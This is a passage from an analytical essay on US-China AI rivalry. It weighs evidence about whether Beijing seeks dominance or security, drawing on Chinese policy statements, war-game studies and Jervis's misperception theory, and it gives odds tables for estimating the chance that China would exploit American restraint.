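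Beijing has tightened rules on dangerous science before. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government first praised the breakthrough, but after an international outcry it punished He, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. But editing embryos offered China no strategic advantage, so the case is weak evidence of what Beijing would give up over superintelligence.

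In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article didn't call for slowing down, and may represent the journal's opinion more than a change of policy. The government could also have been feigning concern before the summit, though a Party journal would be an odd place to do that, because the warning would mislead the Party's own officials too.

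All of this is weak evidence of motive, since a greedy government also wants AI that obeys it. It is better evidence that some people near the top take loss of control seriously, though they may not fear a sudden disaster. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through robotics and contact with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion in software.

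### What joining the talks reveals

China's agreement in 2026 to an AI dialogue and an incident channel is weak evidence of whether it is a security seeker or a greedy state, because it gave up almost nothing. A security seeker would join to reduce the danger, and a greedy state would join to learn about American progress and bargain for chips. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first discussion took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry announced it. Beijing may therefore see AI safety partly as something to trade, but either type of state might. A refusal to talk or an offer to admit inspectors would have been more informative.

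### Is the race an American story?

Much of the American case for firmness starts from the belief that China is racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

His argument rests partly on Chinese policy. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, write that most of China's influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They add that it is unclear whether China's top leaders see AGI as desirable.

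Many people who promote this story about China gain from it through investments and looser regulation, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. In an early example reported by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

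The evidence has shifted since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in September 2025. The strongest contrary reading is that China is racing as fast as its chips allow. Chorzempa, who admits to being an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with American companies in self-improving AI. Edelman thinks both countries use the idea of a race for political ends, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". A commenter on the LessWrong post *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist* would judge China by its large body of research on language models instead of its stated aims, and compares believing those aims to believing that Russia had no plans to invade Ukraine.

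This reading is convincing for some of the companies but weaker for the state. Leaders who expected a decisive race within a few years would probably not have turned down Nvidia's H200 chips. They might have done so if they expected the race in fifteen years, so China could still be racing on a longer timeline.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing now, a greedy China that had never thought much about superintelligence might start thinking about it if the United States held back.

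### Seeing what one expects

Officials rarely weigh evidence neutrally. Jervis argued in 1968 that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold. He didn't consider this irrational, because nobody can interpret scattered facts without some theory, but as a result ambiguous facts seldom change anyone's mind. An official who thinks China is greedy may see its refusal of the H200 chips as preparation for a war in which foreign suppliers would cut it off. An official who thinks China wants security may see the same refusal as protection against the next American export ban.

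Ambiguous facts can even push people further apart. Suppose one official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is greedy and another thinks there is an 80 percent chance. They learn five facts that are equally likely whether or not China is greedy, so neither should change their estimate. But each treats every fact as 1.5 times as likely if their existing view is right. The first official ends at about 3 percent and the second at about 97 percent, and both believe the evidence supports their original view.

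Jervis also thought that governments tend to see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is. An American who makes this mistake will treat Wu's speech, DeepSeek's copying and the article in *Qiushi* as parts of one plan, though they came from two companies and a Party journal.

War games show how teams playing China behave, which is at most indirect evidence of China's aims. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and technology companies trying to build transformative AI. Each turn, a team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort, and a facilitator decides the results. The facilitators concluded that in the games China was "generally more consistent and rational" in its efforts to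 reduce risk, while American elections disrupted long-term plans. They also grew more accepting of China winning, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states.

The people playing Chinese leaders in these games were mostly Westerners interested in AI risk. Twenty-one of the games were played in Britain, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and eight online. At least 39 included some players with expert knowledge of AI, and groups heard of the game mainly by word of mouth. Such players bring to the role of Xi Jinping their own worries about AI and an assumption that China's government can follow a plan for decades because it has no elections, so the games show what these players assume about China.

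The facilitators' assumptions also matter because, as they acknowledge, they helped design the game, judged its events and wrote the paper. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chip controls may have that effect, but a game can't test whether they do if the moderator decides the answer.

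### How American conduct looks from Beijing

Chinese officials also have to judge America's intentions, and they have plenty of alarming evidence. As the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country needed "as large a lead as possible". Washington later put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Defense Department's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

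American executives may sound more threatening to Beijing than American officials do. Transformer summarises a strategy that Dario Amodei set out in 2024, in which authoritarian countries would either become liberal democracies in exchange for the economic benefits of AI or face a stronger, AI-equipped military. The Communist Party sees that as a threat to end its rule. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, but an American who treats Wu's speech as Chinese policy has little reason to object if Beijing treats Amodei's essay as American policy.

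Even if the United States wanted only security, it might have done nearly all of this out of fear of Chinese dominance. American leaders know they are afraid and may assume that Beijing knows it too, which is how Jervis's spiral begins. Chinese officials also have some reassuring evidence. Washington offered to sell the H200 chips and proposed the incident channel, and several of Trump's advisers have dismissed the idea that AGI is near. But Beijing has watched American policy reverse repeatedly and can't know what the next president will want.

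Past American displays of strength have made China work harder to catch up. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead can do. According to The Ideas Letter, the war also convinced Chinese officers that they were decades behind. Their leaders ordered the development of high-tech forces. In 2001 an American spy plane that landed on Hainan Island revealed how vulnerable Chinese communications were, and in 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance. These shocks accelerated China's efforts to build its own satellite navigation system and expand its cyberwarfare forces. This fits a frightened state slightly better than a greedy one, but a greedy state that discovered it was behind would also try to catch up.

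The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it would not otherwise have considered doing so. Americans would probably take an attack as conclusive proof that China is driven by greed, even if fear had prompted it.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race leads each government to read the other's precautions as offensive moves. AI makes the problem worse because a malfunction can look like an attack, and officials who already thought the United States was greedy would be the least likely to believe it was an accident.

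### What estimates can informed people defend?

The next table gives a rough judgement of how much each body of evidence should change the odds that China is greedy rather than a security seeker. Figures above 1 raise those odds, and figures below 1 lower them.

| Evidence | Multiplies the odds of greed by | What it suggests about Chinese beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The state puts adoption ahead of AGI | 0.8 | Leaders don't expect superintelligence soon |
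| Executives talk of AGI and superintelligence | 1.1 | Some companies take both seriously |
| Companies copy American models | 1.1 | Little |
| Investment trails far behind American levels | 1.0 | Little, since chips and capital are short |
| Safety tests, rules and the *Qiushi* warning | 0.9 | Some officials fear losing control of AI |
| China joined the 2026 talks | 0.95 | Little |

Together these multiply the odds by about 0.83. An official who started at 50 percent would end at 45, one who started at 30 would end at 26, and one who started at 70 would end at 66. Public evidence about AI therefore changes estimates only slightly, and people who disagree about China's type mostly do so because of their views on other subjects, such as Taiwan.

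The break-even rule uses p, the probability that China would take advantage of American restraint for any reason. A greedy China might hold back if it feared misaligned AI, and a security-seeking China might take advantage if it distrusted Washington enough. The table shows three combinations that an informed person could defend.

| Reading of China | Chance that it is greedy | Chance that a greedy China would exploit restraint | Chance that a security-seeking China would | p |
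|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, and its fear of losing control is sincere | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Motives unclear, and leaves alignment to others | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Wants dominance, and is racing as fast as chips allow | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Values of p from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 are therefore defensible. A much lower value would require confidence about the motives of a few secretive leaders and their unknown successors. Anyone who puts p much higher would need to explain why China, if it aims to dominate the world through AI, has neither pooled its computing power nor bought all the American chips it could.

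Evidence about China's fear of misaligned AI can matter as much as evidence about its ambition. In the middle row, p falls from 0.35 to 0.20 if the chance that China is greedy drops from 0.50 to 0.20. It falls by the same amount if the chance that China is greedy stays at 0.50 but the chance that a greedy China would exploit restraint drops from 0.60 to 0.30.
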